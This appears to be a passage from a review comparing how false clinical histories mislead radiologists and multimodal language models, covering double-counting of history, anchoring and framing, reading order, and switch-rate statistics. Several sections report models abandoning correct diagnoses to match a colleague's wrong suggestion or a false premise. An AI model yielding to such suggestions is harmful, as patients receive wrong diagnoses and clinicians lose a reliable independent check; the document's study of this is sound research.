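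Models seem to gain more from a history than radiologists do, as we would expect if weaker readers gain more. In the test by von der Stück and colleagues, the history more than doubled the models' accuracy, which was very low without it.

#### Counting the history twice

These comparisons may overstate the benefit. A report can become more accurate just by repeating what the history suggested, and the doctor who ordered the scan already knows the history. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) describes this problem and tests it on women with breast symptoms who had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. Ultrasound readings had a 4.6% higher AUROC when the reader could also see the mammogram. But a doctor has both results, so it is fairer to compare the combined accuracy of the two tests when the ultrasound reader had and hadn't seen the mammogram.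 The differences in combined accuracy were much smaller.

Counting the history twice can also make a doctor overconfident. Suppose the odds that a woman has cancer start at 1 to 16, her history multiplies them by 4, and the film multiplies them by 3. The correct odds are then 12 to 16, a 43% chance. If the radiologist's report already includes the effect of the history and the referring doctor applies it again, the odds become 48 to 16, a 75% chance.

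### Anchoring and framing

Researchers use "anchoring" for both the error of staying too close to your own first impression and the error of staying too close to something you were told. Radiologists often call the second error "framing" when the information comes from the doctor who ordered the examination.

*Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear case of the first. A ten-year-old girl came to the emergency department after a motor vehicle accident, and doctors put a breathing tube into her airway. Her left lung had collapsed, and the on-call radiologist concluded from the CT scan that the main airway to it had torn. A clinician phoned to explain that the intubation had been difficult and asked whether a blocked airway could have caused the collapse. The radiologist rejected the idea. He then read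 that such tears usually come with severe chest injuries, which the girl didn't have, and looked for exceptional cases that supported him. By her second day in hospital, the lung had largely reinflated, and a tear no longer seemed likely.

In that case, the outside information was right and the radiologist should have given it more weight. In another of their cases, a 52-year-old man with metastatic stomach cancer had abdominal pain, and his CT scan showed thickening of the abdominal lining. The radiologist attributed this to the cancer and overlooked a feeding tube that had slipped out of place and was leaking nutrients into the abdomen. The history was true, as it was for the boy with the bone tumor and the injured leg, but relying on it led the radiologist to stop looking too early.

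Most model studies that mention anchoring actually test framing, in which the misleading information comes from outside the model. Dietrich's anchoring prompt supplied a misleading fact, much as Branch's experiment supplied a random number. A model anchored on its own first impression would instead refuse a valid correction, as GPT-4.1 usually did in Yuan and colleagues' test. Reducing one error can therefore make the other worse, since a model that resists misleading information may also resist valid corrections.

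Old reports can mislead radiologists in a similar way. Onder and colleagues describe a man with cancer of the larynx whose follow-up scans all included the tops of his lungs. Earlier reports had attributed the changes there to scarring, and radiologists kept repeating this while a lung tumor grew within the scars.

Brady gives figures from 1,269 errors that a US Army medical center reviewed over eight years. The most common error, at 42%, was missing a visible abnormality. Uncritical reliance on an earlier report accounted for 6%, failure to look at earlier scans for 5%, and an inaccurate or incomplete history for 2%. Ignoring earlier scans caused about as many errors as trusting earlier reports too much. The 2% is probably an underestimate, because reviewers may not have known that a history was wrong, and they could have counted some misled radiologists' errors under faulty reasoning (9%).

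### Looking at the film before reading the history

As a safeguard, Elmore and colleagues proposed that radiologists look at the film and form a preliminary conclusion before reading the history and reaching a final one. They suspected that many radiologists read the history first. They didn't want to withhold the history, because it can show, for instance, that a woman with a lump needs extra views.

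This order would give the radiologist a reading that the history hadn't influenced. Any later change to it would be deliberate, and the radiologist could ask whether the film supported that change. It would also be easier to avoid counting the history twice.

However, a history may help mainly by telling the radiologist where to look. In one study in the review by Castillo and colleagues, six radiologists always described abnormal neck arteries on MRI scans when they were asked about them in the request, and never did otherwise. Radiologists who read an image without a history may therefore miss a finding and then anchor on the impression that the image is normal.

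A second experiment by Berbaum's group, published in 1994, directly tested whether it matters if radiologists get the history before or after viewing the X-ray. Nine radiologists read 64 children's chest and abdominal X-rays three times: once with only the child's age and sex, once with an accurate history given before they viewed the X-ray, and once with the same history given afterward. Their accuracy scores were 0.675 with no history, 0.745 with the history first and 0.693 with the X-ray first. Viewing the X-ray first therefore removed about three quarters of the history's benefit, and the small gain that remained could have been due to chance.

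This is a serious objection to the proposal, but the experiment measured only the drawbacks of the film-first order. All the histories were accurate, so the results can't show how much harm from false histories that order would prevent. Lai and Huang had models describe a picture before receiving the text, but they used only false text, so their results can't show the drawbacks of that order when the text is accurate.

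Whether a radiologist should read the history before or after looking at the film depends on how often histories mislead, and the available figures differ widely. Brady's figure is 2%, but another study in Castillo's review found that incomplete or inaccurate requests could have affected the reading of 135 out of 315 examinations (43%). Some of those requests only left something out, a problem better addressed by improving requests than by reading them later. A radiologist could also look at the film first, read the history, and then search the film again with the history in mind. That might recover much of the benefit of reading the history first, but it would take longer.

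### Radiologists and models on a common scale

No published experiment seems to have tested radiologists and models on the same images with the same misleading history, so nobody can say how many times more often a false history misleads a model than a radiologist. The table lists the closest figures from separate experiments.

| Readers | Misleading context | Readings changed | Errors that matched the suggestion |
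|---|---|---|---|
| Ten radiologists, five mammograms | False history | 40% of all diagnoses | Not reported |
| Radiologists, five CT cases | Incorrect request | 3 of 5 less accurate | Not reported |
| Radiologists, seven chest films | Suggestive history | Not reported | 9 of 9 false positives |
| Ten models, chest X-rays | Rewritten indication | 45.6% of correct labels | 64% of switches |
| GPT-4V Turbo, quiz images | Colleague's wrong suggestion | 73% of correct answers | 93% of switches |

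The models' figures for indications come from Lee et al., and those for the colleague's suggestion come from Buckley et al. In both experiments, most of the models' new errors matched the suggestion. All nine of the radiologists' false positives did too, but with so few errors, the true share could be as low as 66% even if the nine were independent. That is about the same as the models' share with misleading indications.

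The 40% for radiologists and the 45.6% for models aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of all diagnoses and the other is a share of correct labels. Neither figure subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway, so they can't show that radiologists and models are about equally easy to mislead.

#### Three tests with the same material

A few studies give people and models the same material, but none uses a misleading history. Lotfinia and colleagues had three radiologists read the same altered chest films as their models, with no misleading text. The two radiologists who read a balanced set of cases were more accurate than any model.

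*ChatGPT‐Assisted Image Interpretation for Inflammatory Bowel Diseases* compares how well ChatGPT and specialist readers told ulcerative colitis from Crohn's disease in 238 cases, first from images alone and then with a little clinical information. With the information, ChatGPT corrected 38 wrong answers and abandoned 10 correct ones. The specialists corrected 14 and abandoned 5.

ChatGPT changed its answer in 20% of cases and the specialists changed theirs in 8%. Of these changes, 21% of ChatGPT's and 26% of the specialists' were for the worse, a difference that could easily be chance. In this test, ChatGPT was more responsive to the text but not clearly worse at using it. The information was presumably true, so the result doesn't show what either would have done with a false history.

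Jiang and colleagues' false-premise benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison, because a radiologist answered the same misleading questions as the models. The published totals don't give exact switch rates, but they set limits on them. The radiologist failed 5.8% of the false-premise questions, so their switch rate was at most 6%, even if every failure came on a case they read correctly under the ordinary question. GPT-5.5's switch rate was at least 16%. Claude Opus 4.7's was between 1% and 28%, so the totals don't show whether it was easier to mislead than the radiologist.

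At least one strong model accepted false premises more often than one radiologist did. Other radiologists might have done better or worse.

#### Why weaker readers switch more

Comparisons of switch rates between models and radiologists are hard to interpret because models read images less well, and a weaker image reader switches more often even if it weighs the text perfectly. Suppose that half the films are abnormal, the text is right 80% of the time, and every reader knows this and combines the text with the film optimally. The text then multiplies the odds of its answer by 4.

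In the signal detection model, a reader with ability $d'$ reads a share $\Phi(d'/2)$ of the films correctly without text, where $\Phi$ is the share of the normal curve that lies below a given point. When the text is wrong, it overturns this share of the reader's correct readings:

$$\frac{\Phi\left(\dfrac{\ln 4}{d'} - \dfrac{d'}{2}\right) - \Phi\left(-\dfrac{d'}{2}\right)}{\Phi\left(\dfrac{d'}{2}\right)}$$

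The two radiologists in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues averaged 84% accuracy. If the text were wrong, a perfectly sensible reader with that accuracy would misread 27% of the images they would otherwise read correctly. That share would be 59% for a reader with 73% accuracy, the best model's score, and 99% for a reader with 60% accuracy. These three hypothetical readers trust the text equally, and each would make more mistakes overall by trusting it less.

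A model with a higher switch rate than a radiologist may therefore be no more gullible. It may just be getting less information from the image to weigh against the text. A fair test would match the difficulty of the images to each reader, so that radiologists and models had the same image-only accuracy, and then add the same text. For a patient, though, the raw switch rate matters more, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever the reason.

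#### Other differences between the experiments

Models in most of these tests had to pick one answer from a list, whereas a radiologist can describe a finding, name two possible causes and recommend another scan. The radiologists in Elmore's study changed their diagnoses about four times as often as their biopsy recommendations, so many of the changes may have had little effect on the patient's care.

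The studies also chose their cases differently. Babcook's group picked equivocal films, where a history has more influence. Buckley and colleagues kept only images that GPT-4V Turbo had initially diagnosed correctly. Branch and colleagues used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, although cancer is rare in screening.

Radiologists in an experiment usually know they are being studied, even if they don't know the purpose. They may read more carefully than at the end of a long shift, or less carefully because no patient depends on the answer. They can also become suspicious after seeing a few histories that don't fit the images. Researchers usually gave the models each case in a new session, so earlier mismatches couldn't affect their later answers.

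### When the radiologist also sees the model's answer

Hospitals often plan to have a radiologist check the model's output, which helps most if the two make different mistakes. But both would usually receive the same history, so a wrong one could mislead both in the same direction. The model's answer can also influence the radiologist.

In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed cases from text and images with advice from a language model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news article on the study, reports that they did best when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though the format is familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

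A model is less useful as a check on a radiologist if the same films mislead both. In the calculation above, which assumes perfectly sensible readers, a wrong history misleads the radiologist on 27% of the films that both would read correctly without text, and the model on 59%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 16% of these films. If every film that misled the radiologist also misled the model, both would be wrong on 27%, and the model would never be right when the radiologist was wrong. On another 32%, in that case, the radiologist would have been right, but the model's wrong answer might change the radiologist's mind.

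Branch and colleagues suggest that a doctor who gives a second opinion should not see the first. A hospital could apply the same rule by having the radiologist record a reading before seeing the model's answer.
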